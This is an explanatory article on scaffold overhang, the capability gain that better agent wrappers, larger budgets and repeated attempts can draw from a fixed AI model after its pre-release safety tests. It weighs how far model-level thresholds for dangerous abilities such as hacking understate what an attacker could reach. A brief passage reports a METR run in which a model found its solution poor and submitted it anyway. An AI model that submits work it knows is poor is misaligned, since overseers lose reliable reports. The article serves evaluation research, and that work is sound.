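# Scaffold overhang: should capability assessments of AI models allow for future agent wrappers?

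## Models, agent wrappers and capability thresholds

Scaffold overhang is the extra performance that people can get from an AI model after its release by building better software around it, without changing the model itself. It matters mostly for safety testing. Before a model is released, its developer or a government institute may test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and the score helps determine what safeguards the model needs. Such a test requires some software around the model, and people keep improving such software after the test.

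A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, takes in text and returns text. Asked to fix a bug, it can suggest a fix, but it cannot open the file, run the program or check whether the fix worked. A short program removes that limit. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, shows how to write one in about 60 lines. The program sends the model the task and tells it to put any command for the computer between certain markers. It then runs the command it finds between the markers in the reply, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains the command "exit".

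Suppose the task is to fix an error in a file called main.py. The model's first reply might contain a command that prints the file, the next a command that edits it, and the one after that a command that runs it. If the run fails, the program adds the error message to the conversation and the model can try something else. A few more lines of code stop any command still running after 30 seconds and add a note about the timeout. Lieret and colleagues report that an agent of this design scores up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, which is only a few points below highly optimized agents.

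Commercial products add features to the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Besides running commands, Codex gives the model a list of tools and a description of which folders it may write to. When the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

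### Model, wrapper and budget

The model is the set of weights produced by training, which stay fixed unless someone trains it further. The wrapper is the software that runs the model as an agent, including the loop, prompts, tools, memory and any helper agents. Engineers more often call it a scaffold or a harness, and "wrapper" here covers both. They disagree on whether the two terms mean the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, reply format) and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms.

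*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, or wrapper. It splits H into six parts, which determine what the model sees of its surroundings, what goes into each prompt, when the loop continues or stops, which actions are possible, what the system stores, and how it checks and corrects the work. Developers can change any of these parts without changing M. In a 2026 analysis of agent test results, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also count a few other things as part of the wrapper, such as prewritten guides to particular kinds of task, and procedures that collect several answers and take a vote.

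The pairing of model and harness matters because nobody observes a model alone on a task that requires action. Anthropic says that a company testing "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, goes further, concluding that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the setup is a claim about one test configuration.

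A score also depends on the inference budget, meaning the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), attempts, time or money that an agent may use on a task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent with a 50% chance of success in one attempt has an 87.5% chance in three. The relevance of the higher figure depends on whether anyone can tell which attempt worked. It is clear when a break-in to a computer has succeeded, but a faulty recipe for a chemical may look just like a sound one until somebody tries it.

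### Why thresholds attach to models

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a law or a company's own policy requires safeguards, limits or a halt. A threshold could apply to each finished product, including its wrapper, but most proposals apply it to the model, largely for practical reasons.

Training a leading model is expensive, so there are few developers to watch. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Training on that scale also takes large numbers of specialized chips, which a government could track. A wrapper, by contrast, may take an afternoon to write, and many wrappers work with more than one model. Twenty models and five hundred wrappers could make up to ten thousand pairs,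 too many to test one by one. The model's developer also controls the strongest safeguards, since it can restrict access, monitor use or decline to publish the weights. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the developer has that control only until release, because the copies can't be recalled.

The arrangement makes sense, but it relies on one test to represent every wrapper that anyone may later use. The problem is worse for rules based on the computing power used in training rather than on tests. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI scaffolding* points out that many policy proposals depend on such thresholds, which don't account for what users build on top of a model. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that a government that monitored only large training runs would miss cheap improvements made afterwards, and they want governance to cover those improvements and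 deployment too.

Testers try to narrow the gap between a test and later use through elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the score should reflect what the model could do after as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, through further training, better prompts or more computing at the time of use. It also says there is no clear place to stop, since the score could always be improved further, and it leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

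### Wrapper gains and fine-tuning gains

Better wrappers are one of several ways to improve a model after its main training. Davidson and colleagues call all of these post-training enhancements and sort them into five kinds by technique. These kinds do not correspond neatly to whether the weights change, which is the question that matters for overhang. The last column of the table shows whether they change for each kind.

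| Kind of enhancement | What people do | Example from Davidson and colleagues | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Give the model the use of a browser, a calculator or a search engine | WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training on how people browse the web | Yes in WebGPT; no if the wrapper merely describes the tool in the prompt |
| Prompting | Change the text that goes into the model | Chain of thought: worked examples that lead the model to write out its reasoning | No |
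| Scaffolding | Write programs that structure the reasoning and pass information between copies of the model | AutoGPT, which has GPT-4 list sub-tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out | No |
| Choosing among solutions | Generate many answers and submit one | Majority vote, or a "verifier" that rates 100 candidate answers | No for a vote; a verifier is a second model that needs training of its own |
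| Data | Produce better examples for further training | Minerva, Google's PaLM model with further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Yes |

The term "wrapper", as used here, therefore covers more than the row labelled "scaffolding". It also includes prompting, voting and any tool that the model can use without extra training. It excludes enhancements that work through data, because these are fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller scale than the original run and turns M into a different model M′. A trained verifier is hard to classify because the model that writes the answers stays fixed, but the verifier itself has to be trained.

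The distinction between new wrappers and fine-tuning matters because they require different access to the model. A wrapper only needs to send text to the model and receive its replies, which any paying customer of a developer's programming interface can do. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a service through which the developer trains a copy for the customer. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore sell access to the model without offering fine-tuning, but it can hardly forbid customers from using wrappers.

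Fine-tuning may be no less of a worry than wrappers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, so a great many people could fine-tune an open-weight model or build a wrapper for it. An estimate of everything that could happen after release has to count both. The two can also be hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can train its Claude models inside its own wrapper, Claude Code, while adjusting the wrapper to suit the models. When a new model and a new wrapper arrive together and the score goes up, evaluators can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

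### Defining the overhang

Let S(M, H, b) be the score of model M with wrapper H and inference budget b. At release, testers use some wrapper H₀ and some budget b₀. For an actor a, who might be a criminal group, a company or a hobbyist, the overhang at a later time t is

O(a, t) = max S(M, H, b) − S(M, H₀, b₀)

where the maximum runs over the wrappers and budgets available to that actor at time t. The model M is the same in both terms.

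In an invented example, a company's policy requires extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and in the release test the model solves 40%. A year later a well-funded group runs the same weights in a better wrapper, spends twice as much per task and solves 55%. The overhang for that group is 15 points, and the model has crossed the threshold although nobody has altered it. A hobbyist with the same wrapper but little money might reach only 35%. The hobbyist's overhang would be minus 5 points, meaning that the release test overstated what that person could do. Because the overhang depends on who is using the model, a rule-maker has to decide which users' overhang to worry about.

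Time enters in two ways, which become visible if best(a, t) stands for the maximum above:

O(a, t) = [best(a, 0) − S(M, H₀, b₀)] + [best(a, t) − best(a, 0)]

The left bracket is the capability that testers missed on release day, although the actor could already have reached it with a better wrapper or a larger budget. More careful elicitation can reduce it to zero. The right bracket is the capability that has come within the actor's reach since then, which testers could only forecast on release day, however careful they were. It can grow even without new wrappers, because if the price of running the model falls, the same money buys more attempts and best(a, t) can rise.

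*ReCreate* (2026), a paper on building agents automatically, reports a real measurement that comes close to the left bracket. It compares five human-designed wrappers around one fixed model on a set of software issues. The best wrapper solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, so 37 issues that looked like model failures under the best wrapper were solved under another. The paper calls this difference "scaffold-fixable headroom". Each of the other four wrappers missed between 65 and 82 of the 184. A tester who happened to pick the weakest would have recorded 102 solved issues, 45 fewer than with the best.

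The figure of 184 somewhat overstates the effect of the wrappers. To solve that many issues, a user would have to run all five wrappers on every issue and recognize which runs succeeded, so the figure reflects five times as many runs as well as a better choice of wrapper. Agents' results also vary from run to run, so five runs of a single wrapper would probably have solved more issues than one run did. The gap of 45 issues between the weakest wrapper and the best does not depend on pooling their results, though chance may account for some of it too.

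### Neighbouring terms

Scaffold overhang is the part of a model's "elicitation gap" that better wrappers could close after release. "Elicitation gap" is the more common term, and it means the difference between a model's score on a given test and the score the same model would get with a better setup. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, uses it only for differences between wrappers, and found gaps of up to 28 percentage points within one model on a test of general-purpose assistants. *Frontier Lag* uses it more broadly, for any difference in how testers draw out a model's abilities, and coins "publication elicitation gap" for the way that difference shows up in academic papers.

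"Capability overhang" is a broader term still. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses it to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries are getting from them. By that definition, an office that does not use its chatbot adds to the overhang, and training the staff would reduce it, though S(M, H, b) need not change in either case.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, observes that when a wrapper raises a model's score, it is hard to tell whether the wrapper revealed an ability the model already had or supplied a new one. This makes it questionable to attribute the ability to the model. The distinction does not matter to the victim of an attack, who is harmed by the combination either way, but it matters for a threshold that applies to the model. If a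 wrapper contains so much expert guidance that an old and weak model does just as well with it, a high score is little evidence of the new model's ability. A simple check is to run the older model in the same wrapper. The difference between the two scores is a fairer measure of what the new model adds.

### The questions that follow

It is unclear how large the overhang is and whether it is still growing. The measurements so far mostly compare wrappers at a single moment, and Gundlach and colleagues say that their data cannot show how wrappers have improved over time. The overhang might even shrink. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) suggests that stronger models may eventually build for themselves the procedures that developers now supply, though wrappers still gave an advantage in its own experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

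The wrapper a test should use, H₀, depends on the test's purpose, so a regulator has to know what its test is for. SWE-bench runs every model in the same bare loop when the aim is to compare models fairly. Davidson and colleagues want tests for dangerous abilities to use the best enhancements available.

To allow for wrappers that nobody has written yet, Davidson and colleagues would treat any measured score as a lower bound and have safeguards begin some way below the level that causes concern. This leaves open how wide the margin should be, and one that is too wide holds back models that would never have become dangerous.

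## How a wrapper raises what a fixed model can do

A wrapper can change what a model reads, run the commands it writes, and choose among several replies, all without changing how the model turns its input into a reply. These techniques can more than double some scores, but each has limits, and those limits affect how much of a later gain testers could have found on release day.

### Four designs

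*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that most agents still use, in which the model writes a thought before each action. In the version for answering questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues tested Google's PaLM model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. With the loop, PaLM answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% when it acted without writing thoughts and 29.4% when it reasoned without searching. The best result, 35.1%, came from running the loop first and, if it gave no answer within seven steps, taking a vote among 21 answers the model had reasoned out from memory.

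In a hand check of the ReAct loop's failures, 47% involved bad reasoning, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% involved useless search results. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed why the method worked, attributing its success on a household-task game to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task.

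A February 2026 note from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, describes how newer wrappers build on this loop. Codex is still a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files and much longer instructions. Claude Code's main agent is also a simple loop, but it can start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps. Before each action, Triframe, one of METR's own wrappers, has one copy of the model advise on strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and further copies rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. A more complex wrapper does not guarantee a better score, and in METR's comparison neither Codex nor Claude Code clearly beat METR's general-purpose wrappers.

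Most coding agents combine several kinds of loop. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examined the source code of 13 agents, found that 11 add to the basic cycle, for example with a planning stage or a routine that runs the tests and tries again when they fail.

### Tools

A tool's command format matters because a model can find the right fix but format it incorrectly. To edit a file, an agent can write a "diff", a formal list of lines to remove and add, or it can quote the text to be changed and give its replacement. *Lita* (2025) found that quoting and replacing made edits succeed significantly more often, especially with smaller models, which follow instructions less reliably. Strong models could do as well or better with only a command line. A wrapper that helps a weak model may therefore add little to a strong one.

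The information a tool returns also matters. In *AT-AT* (2026), a program rewrote the tools of customer-service agents after analysing records of their work. One task was to switch on roaming for a particular phone. The old tool returned three line numbers for the customer without showing which belonged to that phone, so the agent had to ask the customer and then check the lines one at a time. A new tool looked up the line directly from the phone number, which the old tool could not have done even with a clearer description. The agent finished the task with either tool, but the new one removed several steps at which the agent could go wrong.

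*A Decade in a Day* (2026) found that success on 368 tasks fell from 72.3% to 60.3% when the instructions barred the agent from using commands that only observe its surroundings. In one task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Unable to check which way the chair was facing, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees. It received confirmation that the command had worked, but the chair ended up 90 degrees off the required direction.

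Designers also have to decide how much each tool should do. Guo and colleagues point out that low-level tools such as a command line allow almost anything but are hard to use reliably, while specialized tools are more dependable but may rule out an action that nobody foresaw.

### Context and memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and its reasoning often gets worse well before the window is full. The wrapper has to turn everything that has happened so far into a prompt that fits. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in a Codex session. The agent reads a faulty file, edits it and runs the tests, which produce a very long output. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex has the model write a summary to replace it. If the summary leaves out the details of the test failure, the agent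 may never fix the bug. If it leaves out the edit, the agent may forget that it had already settled on a fix.

The threshold varies by wrapper. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) puts it at about 80% of the window for Claude Code and 90% for Codex. Before asking for a summary, Claude Code tries cheaper measures, such as shortening long tool outputs. A wrapper could in principle keep the full record and write a fresh summary for every request. But Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5 and a history of 800,000 tokens, each summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

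In a test of how much a summary loses, Anthropic's summarizing service received a list of 15,000 items and was told that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The later answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this job, did far better in the same amount of space. The result probably exaggerates the everyday loss, because arbitrary lists are unusually hard to summarize in words and most real tasks contain more that an agent can safely forget.

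Wrappers that don't use summaries do worse on long tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* notes that mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal wrapper, crashes when its context window overflows. Many wrappers also save plans, notes and intermediate results to files that the agent can reread. This helps, but the agent can mistake an outdated note for a current one.

### Planning, roles and parallel helpers

Planning turns a task into a list of smaller ones before the agent acts. Codex and Claude Code both have the model keep a to-do list on long tasks. The list keeps the agent on track, but it can also make the agent persist with a bad plan. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, discovered only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

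A wrapper can also run the same weights in several roles, each with its own instructions and tools. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Claude Code comes with helpers for exploring code, planning and running tests. Each helper has its own copy of the record of files, so agents working at the same time don't corrupt each other's records. Stopping the main agent also stops its helpers. A helper receives a sub-task, runs its own loop and sends back a message. The main agent doesn't have to process the details of the work, but it also doesn't receive anything the message leaves out.

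Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and total computation constant. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, though this threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results. Teams of independent agents, whose work was not checked, amplified errors the most, by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator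 reviewed the work.

The fixed budget gave each member of a team fewer tokens than a lone agent had, whereas an attacker with money could give every member a full budget.

### Many attempts and one answer

Sampling with selection means running the agent many times on one task and submitting one of the results. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The submitted result would be correct that often only with a perfect checker, and real checkers (software tests, votes, other models acting as judges) make mistakes.

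Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the effect exactly. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both correct and acceptable to the checker with probability a = τp, and acceptable at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the wrapper submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance of success after N attempts is

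P(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The right-hand factor is the chance that the checker accepts anything. The left-hand factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct. For p = 10% and a checker that never rejects a correct answer, the formula gives these figures:

| Share of wrong answers that the checker accepts | Success with 5 attempts | Success with 20 attempts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
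| 0% | 41% | 88% | 100% |
| 1% | 40% | 83% | 92% |
| 10% | 34% | 52% | 53% |
| 30% | 24% | 27% | 27% |

Suppose 10 of a model's 100 attempts are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. It will accept 10 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and more attempts leave that ratio the same. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded more generally that false acceptances limit what repeated sampling can achieve, however many attempts are made. They also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

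The other doubtful assumption is independence. Iyengar cites Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that solves problems in a set called MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. At the measured rates, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Checkers also share blind spots. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judge models, so adding judges mostly repeats the mistake.

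The top row of the table applies to hacking, because it is easy to tell whether an attack has succeeded. A test that allows one attempt per target can therefore badly understate what an attacker who keeps trying would achieve with the same model and wrapper.

### Errors over many steps

An agent completes a long task only if every step goes right or the errors are repaired. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps without error is 0.95^20 = 36%. If the wrapper catches and repairs half of the errors, perhaps by running tests after every edit, reliability per step rises to 97.5% and the chance of success rises to 0.975^20 = 60%. Over 100 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 0.6% to 8%.

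*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task an agent can complete, given its reliability per step. If each step succeeds with probability r and there is no further correction, the agent has probability q of completing L = ln q / ln r steps. For an even chance of success, raising r from 95% to 97.5% increases L from 13 steps to 27. A small improvement in a wrapper's error checking can therefore greatly improve performance on long tasks while barely affecting it on short ones.

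Real errors are not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the simple calculation a useful starting assumption but finds that actual runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that error rates rise after a first mistake, and that visible symptoms often appear many steps later. Catching an early error is therefore worth more than the calculation implies, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that it matters more than making fewer errors overall. Early errors are also difficult to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites evidence that models sometimes make their reasoning worse when they try to correct it. It also cites a test called TRAIL, on which the best model located only 11% of the errors in records of agents' work.

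One way around this is to vote on every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a wrapper that cuts a task into very small steps and, at each one, samples answers until one of them leads by a set number of votes. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. The method works only if wrong answers tend to differ from sample to sample. *LEAD* (2026) tested voting on a puzzle with a few especially hard steps. At those steps, the samples kept agreeing on the same wrong move, so more votes did not help.

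### Automatic search for better wrappers

People have traditionally improved wrappers by reading records of failed runs and adjusting the code. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave that job to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The search begins with a few existing wrappers and a set of practice tasks. A program runs each wrapper on the tasks and saves its code, score and a full log of every run. The coding agent looks through these files, forms an idea of why runs failed and writes new wrappers, which the program runs and saves in the same way. A typical search tries about 60 wrappers over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

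The agent wrote better wrappers when it had access to the full logs. On a text-classification task, those wrappers had a median accuracy of 50.0%, compared with 34.6% when the agent had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it also had written summaries of the runs.

Some of the resulting wrappers also helped with new problems and models. One that retrieves solved examples for olympiad-level mathematics raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Evidence from TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is weaker because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same tasks. The search raised Opus 4.6's score from 74.7%, with the better of the two starting wrappers, to 76.4%. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search program on a revised version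 of the set but kept 34 tasks aside for testing. On those tasks, three models averaged 63.2% with the original wrapper and the same with the new ones.

### More frequent success or new tasks

A wrapper can raise a score by helping the model succeed more often on tasks it already sometimes solves, or by enabling it to solve new ones. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two effects. They call the first "elicitation", which is narrower than the word's usual meaning, and the second "expansion".

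Their tool is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Running exactly k attempts would give a noisy figure, so they run a larger number n, count the successes c on each task, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With five attempts, one success and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs and six of them miss the success, so pass@2 is 40%. The final figure is the average over all tasks. If a new wrapper only makes success more frequent, its lead over the old one shrinks as k grows, because the old wrapper gets there in the end. If it makes new tasks solvable, some of the lead remains.

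Each test compared three systems: a model in a basic wrapper, the same model in a wrapper that Meta-Harness had found for it, and a stronger reference model in the basic wrapper. Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate wrappers. Three of the tests were static, so the model read a fixed text and classified it. The model had to give a diagnosis in Symptom2Disease, the criminal charges in a case in LawBench, and the chemicals that react to form a given product in USPTO. For these three tests, the model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the reference was the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

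The other two tests were dynamic, meaning the agent's actions affect what it reads next. On HotpotQA, the model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the reference was Qwen3-32B. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, both were GPT-OSS-120B, but the reference was set to higher reasoning effort.

LawBench is the clearest example of a lead disappearing with more attempts. With one attempt per task, the new wrapper raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 18.9% to 44.0%, 16.05 points above the larger model's, but the larger model had overtaken it by the eleventh attempt. The table gives the share of tasks each system solved at least once across all attempts. Ranges cover wrappers from two separate searches.

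| Test | Attempts per task | Basic wrapper | Optimized wrapper | Stronger reference, basic wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| HotpotQA, hard questions | 128 | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld, hard tasks | 128 | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

The reversal on LawBench bears on whether a wrapper can replace a larger model, whereas scaffold overhang compares the same model under different wrappers. With the model held fixed, the new wrapper raised the score by 25 points when the model had one attempt at each case, and by 3 points when it had 64. Of the 53 cases that the model solved at least once with the basic wrapper, it solved 49 with the new one and lost 4, and it also solved 7 others. The 49 cases solved with both wrappers account for 21 of the 25 points, so most of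 the single-attempt gain came from more frequent success on cases the model could already solve with the basic wrapper.

The Symptom2Disease row is much less informative because the test has 22 possible diagnoses, and 64 blind guesses would include the right one about 95% of the time. Guessing is much less of a problem on LawBench, where an answer can combine several charges.

On HotpotQA, the small model in its new wrapper matched or beat the large one on easy questions at every number of attempts. On hard questions, the new wrapper raised the small model's first-attempt success rate but helped it solve hardly any additional questions. Kim, Seo and colleagues then repeated the search with more weight on hard questions. First-attempt success on these rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, nearly level with the large model. The share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%, five points below the large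 model, a difference of a handful of questions. Over the full set of HotpotQA questions, however, GPT-OSS-20B in an optimized wrapper solved 89.0% within 128 attempts, against 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B in the basic one.

AppWorld provides the strongest evidence in the table for expansion, because the new wrappers added 6 to 10 points on hard tasks even after 128 attempts. But the same model did at least as well without a new wrapper when it thought for longer, so a tester would have found a gain of that size by raising the reasoning effort.

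A wrapper can let a fixed model answer a question it otherwise could not. One HotpotQA question, for example, depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The basic wrapper searched twice, but its second query merely restated the question. In 128 runs it never retrieved the passage on the producer, George Litto, and it reported that the passages did not mention a producer. The optimized wrapper used its second search to look up the film that the first had identified. It retrieved the passage in 125 of 128 runs and gave the right answer in 122. The model could evidently use the passage once it had it, but repeating the old query would not have retrieved it, however many times the model tried.

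A wrapper tuned to one set of tasks can also lower performance on another. *Elicitation or Expansion?* applied the wrapper tuned on the three classification tests to three new ones. The share of tasks solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than with the basic wrapper. The wrapper's code partly explains the drop. When a test had many short labels, the wrapper used a prompt that allowed several labels per answer, which suits criminal charges. On a set of bank customers' questions, each with exactly one correct label, the model sometimes gave two and got no credit.

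### What repeated attempts can reveal in a test

A tester can partly anticipate better wrappers by running a simple one many times and counting a case as solved if any attempt succeeds. On LawBench, the basic wrapper solved 53% of cases within 64 attempts at each, more than the 44% that the optimized wrapper later solved in a single attempt. This scoring works because the tester knows the answers. A real user may have no way to tell which attempt is correct, so the 53% is better treated as a warning of what a future wrapper could achieve routinely.

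Wang and colleagues found much the same with stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini). They gave each method five rounds on the revised Terminal-Bench. With no correct answers to learn from, a single attempt in the original wrapper scored 68.2% on average. Five attempts, from which the model picked the one it judged best, scored 72.3%, and a wrapper revised over five rounds scored 67.4%. When the methods could use the official tests to recognize success, five plain attempts solved 82.0% of tasks and five rounds of wrapper revision solved 79.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

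They got the opposite result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. An agent that could rewrite its wrapper as it played scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for one that used the same number of actions to refine its play in a fixed wrapper. For GPT-5.6 Terra the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The scores reflect both how far the agent gets and how efficiently it plays relative to people. Some of the gain came from better notes, but much of it came from skills and tools the agents wrote for themselves, including one that shows what changed between two frames of the game. In one game GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

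Repeated attempts are therefore a good guide to later gains when the model already has all the information it needs, as in the classification tests, but a poor one when a new wrapper would show the agent something the old one never did. If an agent fails every attempt at a task, a tester can help distinguish these cases by checking the logs to see whether the necessary information ever appeared in its prompt. For *Blow Out*, the logs would have shown 128 runs without the crucial passage, which suggests that the wrapper contributed to the failures at least as much as the model did.

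The evidence for this is still thin. *Elicitation or Expansion?* covers open-weight models of at most about 120 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and relies on one search method and a few searches per test. A stronger model might have written the better query for *Blow Out* without help, in which case the wrapper would have added nothing. A model that fails a task 128 times may also be able to solve it one time in a thousand. Wang and colleagues used much stronger models, but tested them on only one set of command-line tasks and a small number of games. Neither study tested hacking. A hacking agent knows only what its scanning tools report about the target, so hacking may have more in common with the games than with LawBench.

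## How much the choice of wrapper changes test results

Changing only the wrapper around a model sometimes moves its score by 30 percentage points or more and sometimes has no measurable effect. Most of the largest gaps come from comparisons in which one wrapper lacks something the task requires, such as a memory of earlier reasoning. Wrappers that all supply the basics usually score within about ten points of each other, though their costs can differ much more.

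### General-assistant tasks

Starace published his hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. He tested three wrappers on GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. He used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. The first wrapper was the ReAct loop. The second had the model play a planner, an actor and a rater who could send the work back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a fresh conversation.

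The table shows the gap between the best and worst wrapper for each model, in percentage points. It gives two figures because Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the testing software could not read, which spoiled 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning wrappers.

| Model | Level 1, errors counted as wrong | Level 1, errors left out | Level 2, errors counted as wrong | Level 2, errors left out |
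|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

For Opus at Level 2, the gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. It is 14 if every spoiled attempt would have failed anyway, and 28 if those attempts would have succeeded as often as the other attempts.

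Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their wrappers. With errors excluded, the three Claude models fit that prediction at Level 1, where the gap between wrappers falls from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest, but the gap does not fall at Level 2. The best wrapper also differed between models. A wrapper that planned first and acted afterwards gave Gemini its highest Level 2 score, 86.0% compared with 69.4% for ReAct, but cut Haiku's Level 1 score from 45.9% to 22.6%.

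The main weakness is that the wrappers had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning wrappers had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28-point gap therefore reflects the tools as well as the design of the loop. The two planning wrappers had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loop. At Level 2, counting only completed attempts, Opus scored 84.9% in one and 82.4% in the other, which suggests that the way planning was organized contributed little to its large gap. Haiku scored 53% and 25% in the same comparison, and Gemini 75% and 86%, so the loop alone can matter a good deal.

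Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, contrary to his original plan. A separate planning stage may partly replace that reasoning, in which case the gaps would be smaller with reasoning on. The smallest gaps may also be noise. The highest and lowest of three noisy scores will differ even if the wrappers are equally good. At Level 1, the margin of error on a single score was often about ten points either way, so GPT-5.5's 4-point gap could easily be chance.

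### Coding tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR mostly uses two general wrappers of its own, ReAct and Triframe. Many engineers credit two other wrappers, Claude Code and Codex, with much of the practical improvement in coding agents during 2025, and critics have argued that METR's figures must therefore understate what the models can do.

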